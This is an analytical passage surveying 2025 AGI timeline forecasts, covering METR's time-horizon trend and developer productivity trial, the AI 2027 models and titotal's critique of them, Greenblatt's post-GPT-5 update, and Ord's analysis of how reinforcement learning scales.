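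Increasing the time horizon from one hour to 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, that would take 4.2 years, until about May 2029. METR's own central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Requiring 80% reliability lowers the starting point to 15 minutes, which would move the date to about May 2030.

The date at which models reach a one-month horizon depends mostly on the doubling time. Models from 2024 and early 2025 seemed to be improving faster than the long-term trend. Lifland and Jurkovic read the first version of the paper as giving these models a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would put the one-month horizon in about April 2027. The revised paper gives 143 days for 2024 models, which would put it in January 2028. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in the faster trend because it rested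 on only seven frontier models.

Errors in the level matter much less. If METR had overstated every horizon by a factor of ten, models would need 3.3 more doublings, or about two more years, to reach a given horizon. This is probably the main reason the paper influenced timelines so much. Even a critic who thought the tasks were far too easy would have to expect models to complete month-long software projects in the early 2030s if the trend continued.

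There were two main reasons to doubt that the trend would apply to real work. First, a program scored every task, whereas real projects rarely have automatic scoring and often involve other people, limited resources and changing conditions. Second, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an analysis of METR's results, noted that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be scored automatically. The models may therefore have been improving fastest on the kind of task METR could measure. METR partly checked this by rating its longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the others. That is mildly reassuring, although even the messiest tasks were scored automatically.

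An agent's measured time horizon also depends on which humans are timed. METR tested agents on a few of its own programming tasks, which took outside contractors 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. So an agent with a one-hour horizon may only manage tasks that an experienced employee finishes in a few minutes.

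A more recent criticism, in Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), concerns the scale itself. They recalculated the horizons without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models passed through this easy stretch before the paper came out. This may explain some of the apparent acceleration, and if so, forecasters were wrong to project all of it forward.

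METR attributed most of its uncertainty to these questions of realism and to possible changes in the trend, but its two-year interval did not account for either. Training models specifically as agents or using AI to do AI research could speed up the trend, while limits on the growth of computing power could slow it down.

### The two models behind AI 2027

In the *AI 2027* scenario, a leading AI company develops a superhuman coder in 2027, and its AI systems then speed up AI research. The supporting forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic used two models to estimate when such a coder would arrive.

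The time-horizon-extension model extends METR's trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, using a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-term and recent figures. The forecasters also had to guess the horizon that a superhuman coder requires. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real tasks measured against the best humans, but he set a much longer horizon for METR's tidier tasks and less expert humans.

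The model also needs an assumption about whether the doubling time stays constant. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Both gave 10% to growth that slows down, and the rest to a constant doubling time. The table shows how much this assumption matters, starting in March 2025 and leaving out every other part of the model.

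| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. Reaching it takes more than two extra years if the doubling time is constant, but only eight extra months if each doubling is faster than the last. The shrinking doubling times (4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on) add up to 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever the requirement.

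Kwa and colleagues noted that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon, because a system that matches people on tasks of every length has no length at which it fails. With a constant doubling time, the horizon stays finite on every date. Lifland and Jurkovic also argued that for a person, the step from one-month to two-month projects is smaller than the step from one-day to two-day projects. Someone who can manage a month-long project already has most of the planning skills needed for a longer one.

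They were unsure whether this would be true of AI systems, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. Their other evidence was METR's shorter doubling time for recent models, which they acknowledged rested on few data points. The shorter doubling time is also weak evidence that the rate keeps rising, because a single speed-up caused by reasoning models would look the same.

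The full model adds about four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, subtracts about one month for the gap between internal and public systems, and accounts for AI tools speeding up research along the way. It draws most of these inputs from wide probability distributions. Lifland's median was August 2027, earlier than both dates in his row of the table, so the other assumptions must have brought it forward considerably.

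The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts from RE-Bench instead. The best AI score was about 0.6, and Lifland and Jurkovic treated 1.5 as roughly the best score a human could achieve in eight hours. They extrapolated past scores along a logistic curve and predicted that AI would reach 1.5 in 2026. They then listed what such a system would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. Their median estimates were as follows:

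| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks at 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

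The sum of the medians is only a rough guide to the total, and the calendar time is shorter because AI speeds up the research. Lifland's median estimate was that algorithmic progress would be 8.5 times as fast with a superhuman coder, with the speed-up building gradually until then.

The FutureSearch forecasters were the most optimistic of the three about the time-horizon gap, but they expected a much longer wait because they put the other gaps at about 62 months in total, compared with Lifland's 24.5. The disagreement was therefore mostly about abilities that METR's tasks don't test, so more data on time horizons could not have settled it.

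| Median for the superhuman coder (80% interval) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The overall forecasts also account for factors outside the models. FutureSearch's forecasters, for example, added about a year, mainly because governments might intervene, or AI companies might suffer setbacks or not make a superhuman coder their top priority.

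The agreement between the two models is weaker support for an early date than it looks, because both use METR's doubling times. Lifland and Jurkovic calculated their largest gap, the time-horizon gap, from those doubling times, and Jurkovic co-wrote METR's paper. Within weeks, Lifland also revised both models in response to criticism, which moved their median dates more than a year later.

### Kokotajlo, Lifland and the year 2027

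The scenario is set in 2027 because its authors considered that one of the most likely single years for a superhuman coder to arrive, though their median forecasts were later. When it was published, Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author and a former OpenAI employee, had a median of 2028 for AGI, and Lifland's was 2031.

That winter, Kokotajlo had moved his median to a later year, while the Metaculus community was moving its forecast earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's record of past forecasts, his median was 2027 from late 2022 through January 2025, and he changed it to 2028 in February. He wrote that he did so mainly because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument had convinced him, and that it probably convinced him because events such as the slowdown in pretraining had already shaped his intuitions.

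Lifland's median moved earlier, from 2035 in mid-2024 to 2032 in December and 2031 in April. In December he cited early versions of the timelines model, which gave shorter timelines than he had expected, and higher RE-Bench scores than he would have guessed. In April he cited the finished models. The two men were working on the same project, and much the same analysis moved their forecasts in opposite directions. The gap between their medians narrowed from eight years in mid-2024 to three by April.

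Both responses to the shared evidence seem reasonable. Kokotajlo's 2027 forecast left almost no time for an AI to get from passing benchmarks to doing the whole job, so a list of the remaining gaps counted against his date. Lifland had allowed many more years than the gaps turned out to require.

The slowdown in pretraining could also move forecasts in either direction, depending on what a forecaster had already assumed. For people who had doubted that any new method would replace pretraining, o3 was a reason to expect AGI sooner. Kokotajlo had expected AGI by 2027 for more than two years, since long before anyone outside OpenAI had seen a reasoning model. His forecast probably already assumed a breakthrough of this kind but didn't allow for the slowdown in pretraining.

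### Todd's case for AGI by 2030

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours made the fullest argument for short timelines in this period. *The case for AGI by 2030* (Todd, 2025), published in the same month as *AI 2027*, brought together the separate pieces of evidence. Todd did not consider AGI by 2030 guaranteed, but thought there was "a surprisingly good argument for it".

One of the argument's two parts is an extrapolation. Companies were using more computing power, letting models think for longer and building software that allowed them to work through multi-step projects. If these trends continued, AI systems could surpass people in various fields by 2028 and begin to speed up research in AI, software engineering and science.

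Todd also expected the growth of computing power and of the AI research workforce to run into bottlenecks around 2030. Progress depends on both, so either transformative AI arrives by about then or progress slows considerably. The years up to 2030 are therefore unusually likely to bring AGI, and the years after less so.

Anyone who accepts this will have a very unstable median. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of AGI is 14% in each year from 2026 to 2030 (if it hasn't yet arrived) and 3% a year after that. The median falls in 2030. If the yearly chance before 2031 is 12%, the median moves to 2032, and if it is 10%, to 2036. Lowering the yearly chance by four percentage points delays the median by six years because the lost probability has to be made up after 2030, at only 3% a year. This may explain some of the large swings in published medians during 2025.

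The main objection to the extrapolation, which Todd discusses, is that AI systems remain poor at ill-defined work, work that needs a lot of context and very long projects. Most of the rapid progress was on problems with clear answers. METR's experiment with its own programming jobs offers one way to estimate the effect of missing context. If an AI's horizon is 5 to 18 times shorter when measured against experienced employees, it needs 2.3 to 4.2 more doublings, a delay of 16 to 29 months at seven months per doubling. On Todd's view of the bottlenecks, even that delay could push AGI into the years after 2030, when progress would be slower.

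The delay could also be far longer, because the calculation assumes that AI improves as quickly at high-context work as at checkable problems, only from a lower starting point. METR's comparison of messy and tidy tasks supports this assumption, but only within a set of software tasks that a program can mark. Nobody had a comparable trend for the rest of a job in April 2025, so forecasters had to rely largely on their own judgement of how far the training would generalise.

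## May to July 2025: agents in real work and errors in the forecasting models

In the middle of 2025, forecasters got their first substantial evidence about how far skill at problems with checkable answers carried over to ordinary work. Expectations for AI agents were high. In January, Sam Altman had suggested that they might join the workforce that year, and OpenAI had released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. The more general ChatGPT agent followed in July.

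Fine-tuning models to follow instructions had made them better at almost everything users asked for, and Wiblin thinks this led people to expect the same from training in reasoning. Reasoning models became much better at mathematics, logic and coding, but they still couldn't book a flight or successfully organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told him that they had lengthened their own timeline as a result. The employee now ruled out easy generalisation, which had been one plausible route to very rapid progress.

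Wiblin was looking back from January 2026, and a failed flight booking is only an anecdote. Software work offered better measurements. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) described preliminary results for agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to work on several large open-source projects without human help. The agents could often write the core of a requested change correctly, but they didn't meet all of a project's requirements, typically because they left out important documentation or tests or broke the project's style rules. A program that checked only the core function would have passed much of the work that a maintainer would have sent back.

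### METR's trial of experienced developers

The same paper mainly reported METR's randomised trial of how AI tools affect skilled people's work. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks with the tools available between February and June 2025. They had worked on their projects for five years on average and made about 1,500 contributions each. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

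Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including any time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

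Earlier studies had often measured lines of code or the number of completed changes. AI can increase both without getting more useful work done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing. METR avoided this by fixing the tasks before the coin flip and measuring only the time they took.

The measured effect was the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without it, minus one. A negative result would mean AI saved time. The last column below applies each percentage to a task that takes two hours without AI, about the average length in the trial.

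| | Change in completion time | A two-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 143 minutes |

The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' earlier estimates. METR's figure of 19% adjusts for this.

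METR's confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the trial only narrowly ruled out that AI made no difference. It was much stronger evidence against the 20% time saving the developers thought they had made. This mistake may matter more to forecasters than the slowdown itself, because programmers' impressions are the easiest evidence to collect on whether AI is speeding up research. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't bad at estimating in general.

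METR labelled what the developers were doing in 74 of the screen recordings. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the output and reviewing it. They were also idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

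Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well and worked on large, complex code. The AI was often unreliable and lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge. The sample was too small to establish any one of these explanations with confidence.

### What the trial could and couldn't show

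METR noted that most programmers don't work mainly on mature projects they have known for five years, and that its result is compatible with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The result also doesn't rule out that better prompting or later models would speed up the same developers. METR (2025) later acknowledged that any short summary of its findings is necessarily inaccurate, but preferred to write its own because people with less context would otherwise do it.

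Willison, a software developer and blogger, suspected that AI tools take much longer to learn than most people expect. He pointed out that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor, and that one of those who gained most from AI was also among the most experienced with it. METR's data give this explanation little support. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. But the study had only 16 participants, so neither side can be very confident.

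After the results came out, one participant said they had avoided submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If others did the same, the trial missed some of the work where AI helps most.

METR's own time-horizon data also makes the slowdown less surprising. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a one-hour horizon, the logistic curve described earlier gives a 33% chance of success on a two-hour task. But these were two hours of an expert's time. If outside contractors would again need 5 to 18 times as long, a two-hour task would count as 10 to 36 hours on the time-horizon scale, and the predicted chance of success would fall to between 3% and 9%.

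This comparison is rough, since the developers used AI as an assistant rather than handing over whole tasks. Still, work from a tool that would usually fail to finish the job alone could easily take more time to check than it saves. Forecasters who had read the time-horizon paper closely therefore had less reason to revise their dates than those who had taken a one-hour horizon to mean that AI could do any task that takes a programmer an hour.

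### The repeat with newer tools

METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The estimate for the returning group had changed from a slowdown to a speedup, but both intervals include no effect.

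The study had become difficult to run because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to report how long each task took.

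METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its measurements understated the effect. But it called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The refusals suggest developers valued the tools highly, though participants in the first trial had also believed in a benefit the measurements didn't show.

Nobody had these results in July 2025, but there were reasons not to treat the 19% slowdown as permanent. The participant who had held back tasks thought the models had improved greatly since February, and that citing the result in another three months would be a mistake.

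### Patel's argument about learning on the job

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had given a more general explanation for the gap between impressive models and useful ones. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he argued that models lack continual learning, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills while they work. Wiblin explains that people improve after just a couple of examples, and that new employees become far more useful over their first few months as they learn what works, while an AI system in the same job soon stops improving. A model could therefore get better at exams every year without coming much closer to replacing an employee.

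METR's trial fits this argument quite well. The developers said the AI didn't use the unwritten knowledge they had gathered over the years, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. But unreliable AI would also have slowed them down, whether or not it could learn.

The best reply is probably that a system doesn't need to learn permanently if it can pick up the context of a job during one long task. A new employee typically needs a month or so to do this. If time horizons kept doubling, models might be able to handle tasks of that length without any new method of learning.

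Most benchmark tasks require little prior context, which weakens this reply. Longer horizons on such tasks don't show that a model can work out how a particular office operates. An employee also keeps what they have learned for the next project, while a model that learned only within a task would have to start again.

Patel's critics can also point to the industry's record. Wiblin says AI companies have repeatedly found something new to scale up once an older method gave diminishing returns, and that they might do so again with continual learning, though he saw little visible progress on it during 2025. Patel's argument seems like a reasonable basis for widening a forecast as well as moving it later, since an unsolved research problem could take a decade or need only one good idea.

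### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 models

The models that had supported some of the earliest dates turned out to have serious problems. On 19 June, titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), which examined the code and reasoning behind the *AI 2027* timelines forecast. titotal had corresponded with the forecasters about the errors for several weeks.

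The main target was the superexponential curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters had described it in words, and titotal worked out the equation:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 − α*t* / *T*₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

Here *H*₀ is the time horizon at the start, *T*₀ is the first doubling time, α is the reduction at each doubling and *t* is the time since the start. The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at *t* = *T*₀/α. This is the 45-month limit described earlier, and it doesn't depend on the starting horizon.

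The table shows how long it takes, from two starting points, to reach Jurkovic's requirement of a month and a half. Both calculations use the same doubling time and leave out the rest of the model.

| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 17.2 years | 3.7 years |

Making an AI's starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays reaching the goal by only 15 months on the superexponential curve, but by more than 13 years if the doubling time is constant.

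A Reddit user had run the full simulation with the 15-nanosecond start. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal cites this run as evidence that the starting point matters little, but the later median shows that it mattered a good deal across the whole simulation. Presumably the runs without superexponential growth produced most of that delay. The criticism applies fully only to the superexponential runs, which were fewer than half of the total.

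The size of the reduction, by contrast, strongly affects the date, but the April version fixed it at 10% in every simulation. titotal found no good reason for that number. On this curve, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes only about 60% as long as going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this because there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones, and language models depend heavily on examples.

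The forecasters had also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and they took this as support for superexponential growth. titotal replied that it was evidence against such growth. If companies had held older models longer before release, the intervals between finished models were longer than the release dates suggested, and recent growth was slower than it looked.

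### How the curves fitted the past

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced earlier progress. The simulations assumed that AI tools were already making algorithmic research 1.1 times as fast, and that this speed-up would grow until the arrival of a superhuman coder. Extended back to 2022, the equation gave a speed of about 0.6. On titotal's reckoning, this means that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself had estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

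In that equation, a speed of 1.0 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 would imply a speed-up of only 1.17 for a superhuman coder, whereas Lifland's median estimate was 8.5. With the speed-ups included, Jurkovic's median superexponential curve didn't match METR's past data at all. The supposedly exponential version also grew superexponentially, and it fit the data only moderately well.

A better fit to past data wouldn't have determined the date either. titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and they fit almost equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon before 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months in 2030. Eleven points are too few to show which curve is right, and the full *AI 2027* model had even more parameters, at least nine.

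The benchmarks-and-gaps model, which the forecasters preferred, had a similar problem. The simulation code used dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement instead of the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to RE-Bench scores. The fitted curve gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027 for matching the best human score. Lifland's own interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal first called this a falsehood, but withdrew the word after finding the judgement-based dates in a table.

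A widely shared chart also seemed to show new AI models following the *AI 2027* curve, but titotal established that neither timelines model had produced that curve. The version of the chart on the website showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an 80% horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out the two oldest models, which fitted less well. The chart misled anyone who took it as a successful early test of the forecast, even though Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander had described the evidence as weak.

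### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, thanked titotal and awarded a $500 bounty for finding the errors. He accepted that the chart didn't represent the model and withdrew the argument about release dates. He also agreed that the write-up should have made clear that the "exponential" case still accelerated and that the RE-Bench dates included judgement. He thought it plausible that the model shouldn't have used RE-Bench at all.

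He still favoured superexponential growth, though, and found it most convincing at very long horizons, where going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks seemed likely to be far easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. Without it, he said, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 became much less likely, but the chance was still above 10%. He also defended using judgement, because a forecast based only on measured trends would leave out important unmeasured factors. Neither he nor Kokotajlo had yet examined titotal's section on research speed-ups in detail, so they did not initially respond to the poor match with 2022.

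Other readers disagreed about how much accuracy to demand. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the challenge but said titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* praised the critique. Its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to roughly zero when running the code, because the curve looked suspicious.

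Lifland was probably right that some judgement is unavoidable. But if the forecasters chose the most important numbers by intuition, the simulation gives that intuition less independent support than its detail suggests. Lifland had tried not to adjust the parameters to fit his existing beliefs, but said he had probably done so to some extent. He also agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

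He had put a revised model online on 8 June, before the critique appeared. Its two versions had median arrival dates of 2029 and 2030 for the superhuman coder, each two years later than in April. They still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027. He first replied that the critique wouldn't move his overall median significantly, but later added that the resulting changes to the model plausibly would.

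### The forecasts that changed

Lifland's median for AGI, in the TED-AI sense, was 2031 in April. On 28 June he put it at roughly 2032 and gave AGI by 2027 a 15% to 20% chance, as FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) records. In July he moved it to 2033. The AI Futures Project attributes the July forecast to corrections to its timelines model and to "downlift", where AI tools slow people down, as in METR's trial.

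About half of the two-year change therefore came before METR published its trial. The trial could still have influenced that half. Becker and colleagues thank Lifland among the reviewers who commented on the design and drafts, so he may have known the result early. The model corrections were probably the larger cause. They had moved the model's own medians by about two years, but they probably moved Lifland's overall forecast by less, because it already allowed for the model being wrong. The trial could therefore account for some of the change, perhaps a year or less.

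The trial was relevant to his forecast because, in the model, AI tools speed up AI research well before they can automate it. If the best tools of early 2025 slowed down experienced programmers, the speed-up at that time may have been close to zero. But the result doesn't transfer directly, because researchers at AI companies write a lot of new experimental code, and METR thought AI might be much more helpful for that. Kokotajlo also said the trial had lengthened his timelines "somewhat".

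FutureSearch lists Jurkovic as moving from a median of about three years to about four. His milestone was AI that could automate more than 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2022. FutureSearch dates his comment to July 2025, the month of the developer trial, but he was commenting on METR's time-horizon results, published in March, and probably wrote the comment that spring. He called those results one of the most important so far for his personal timelines.

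The same results also led him to give less probability to very late dates. This combination makes sense because steady progress on longer tasks weakened the case that language models would never manage them, while a doubling time of seven months still implied a wait of several years. One reader replied that four years of the trend would bring only 50% reliability on 256-hour tasks, whereas human workers are reliable over years. Another answered that reliably doing tasks that take a week or a month would be enough to automate a great deal of work.

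## August 2025 to January 2026: GPT-5 and later dates

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the longest of any model it had tested. Progress was slightly faster than the long-term trend implied, but some forecasters had thought 2025 might bring a much bigger jump. Over the next six months, several of the best-known forecasters moved their AGI dates later.

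### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, forecasts when AI research and development (AI R&D) will be fully automated, meaning that AI systems do all the work of producing better AI systems. In Redwood's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that he had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, especially on programming tasks that a computer can check. If companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and got larger training runs to work well, models might have reached an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 fell 1.8 doublings short.

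Greenblatt estimated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. However, the faster rate could have come from a single jump when o3 was released, followed by more ordinary progress. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

Two working weeks are 80 hours, or 35 times GPT-5's first published horizon. Reaching 80 hours would take 5.1 doublings. At 170 days per doubling, that would happen in late December 2027, which matches Greenblatt's forecast of two-week tasks around the start of 2028. At 135 days per doubling, it would happen in about July 2027, and at 210 days, in July 2028.

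A two-week horizon at 50% reliability is still far from full automation. On the same trend, Greenblatt expected 80% reliability on month-long tasks in about four years, or August 2029. He thought it would then take roughly two years to automate research engineering, and another three months to a year and a half to automate the rest of AI R&D. These estimates add up to full automation of AI R&D between late 2031 and early 2033.

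At the beginning of 2025, he had given a 25% chance of full AI R&D automation by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. He lowered these to about 15% and 45%. Automation by 2029 would probably require AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. He thought this was only about 25% likely, because the length of tasks AI could complete at that reliability would have to double every 96 days.

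### How above-trend progress can lengthen a timeline

Forecasters update by comparing a year's progress with what they expected, so a timeline can reasonably lengthen even after a year of faster progress than usual. Greenblatt had given real weight to a much faster year. The table illustrates this update with three possible rates of progress. Its probabilities are invented, but chosen to add up to roughly Greenblatt's totals.

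| Rate of progress | Belief in January 2025 | Belief in August 2025 | Automation by start of 2029 | Automation by start of 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above trend | 30% | 10% | 65% | 80% |
| On or slightly above trend | 50% | 80% | 10% | 44% |
| Stalling | 20% | 10% | 2% | 20% |

In January, the chance of automation by 2029 is 0.30 × 65% + 0.50 × 10% + 0.20 × 2%, or 25%. By August it has fallen to 15%, and the chance by 2033 has fallen from 50% to 45%. A year slightly above trend makes both the fastest scenario and the stalling scenario less likely. The fastest scenario supplies most of the chance of an early date, so reducing its weight lowers that chance considerably. Reducing the weight of the stalling scenario adds a little to the chance of a later date.

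Greenblatt recognised this second effect. He thought steady progress in 2025 made it less likely that AI had begun to level off soon after GPT-4, and that there was a reasonable case for raising the 2033 figure. But he didn't think this outweighed the absence of unusually fast progress. Someone who had expected a stall at the start of the year could reasonably have shortened their timeline after seeing the same results.

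One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. That is a fair point about GPT-5, but Greenblatt was judging the whole year. Several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had not produced a very large jump in capability.

### Ord on where the gains came from

Greenblatt had mentioned that reinforcement learning might give diminishing returns. In October, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord made a much fuller case for this. He didn't give a date for AGI, but his arguments were a reason to doubt that the previous year's trend could continue.

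The first was about inference scaling. Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed it was built on. Reasoning models usually write much longer answers, so comparing scores alone mixes the effects of better training and more computation per question.

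Ord separated the two by plotting the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it produced, then reading off what it would have scored with as few tokens as the older model used. The difference between that score and the older model's was the gain from training alone, and the rest of the gain came from letting the reasoning model write more.

| Test | Gain from training at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
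|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first test, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens, so each cost about 30 times as much. A company pays for training once, but for the longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

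Ord accepted that the older model couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, and that reinforcement learning taught the new one to do so. The 82% is therefore the share of the improvement that the company has to keep paying for. It doesn't mean that a company could have got most of the improvement without the training. The analysis also covers only one pair of models.

### How much a model learns from reinforcement learning

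In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord argued that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information for the computation it uses. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token and immediately receives the correct one, which can provide about three bits of information. In reinforcement learning on a task marked pass or fail, it may produce thousands or millions of tokens before it receives the mark.

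A pass or fail mark carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the mark carries an average of −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. This equals 1 bit when *p* is 50%, about 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. Pass or fail marks therefore provide the least information when a company is trying to make a fairly reliable agent very reliable.

Ord estimated that early reasoning models used more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, and he guessed a million tokens for tasks at the limit of what o3 could do. At a million tokens, each attempt provides less than a millionth of a bit of information per token, so pretraining provides over a million times as much information for similar computation. The gap would be larger for longer tasks.

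Ord then had to explain why reinforcement learning had worked so well. He hypothesized that it teaches a narrow set of skills deeply but gives up the breadth that came from pretraining on text on a wide range of subjects. If so, progress on the tests a company trains for would be a weaker guide to untested abilities than it used to be. This fits the disappointing experience with agents in mid-2025, though there are other possible explanations for that experience.

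He cautioned that the calculation gives only an upper limit on what a model could learn, and that a task can award partial marks. He also noted that much of the information in internet text is nearly worthless, whereas knowing whether an attempt succeeded is almost always useful.

### How much further reinforcement learning could scale

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord used the charts OpenAI had published with o1 and o3. Using 100 times as much computation per question raised o1's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times as much computation.

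In general, matching the gain from a given increase in inference compute requires increasing reinforcement learning compute by the square of that factor. Ord combined this rule with estimates that a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, gives the same gain as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Matching that step with reinforcement learning would then take a million times as much compute.

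This had not mattered much so far because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of training computation. As an illustration, Ord suggested that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning between o1 and o3 might have raised total training computation from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining. But once reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pretraining, as a chart from xAI implied for Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought there might be room after GPT-5 for one more tenfold increase that added little to the total.

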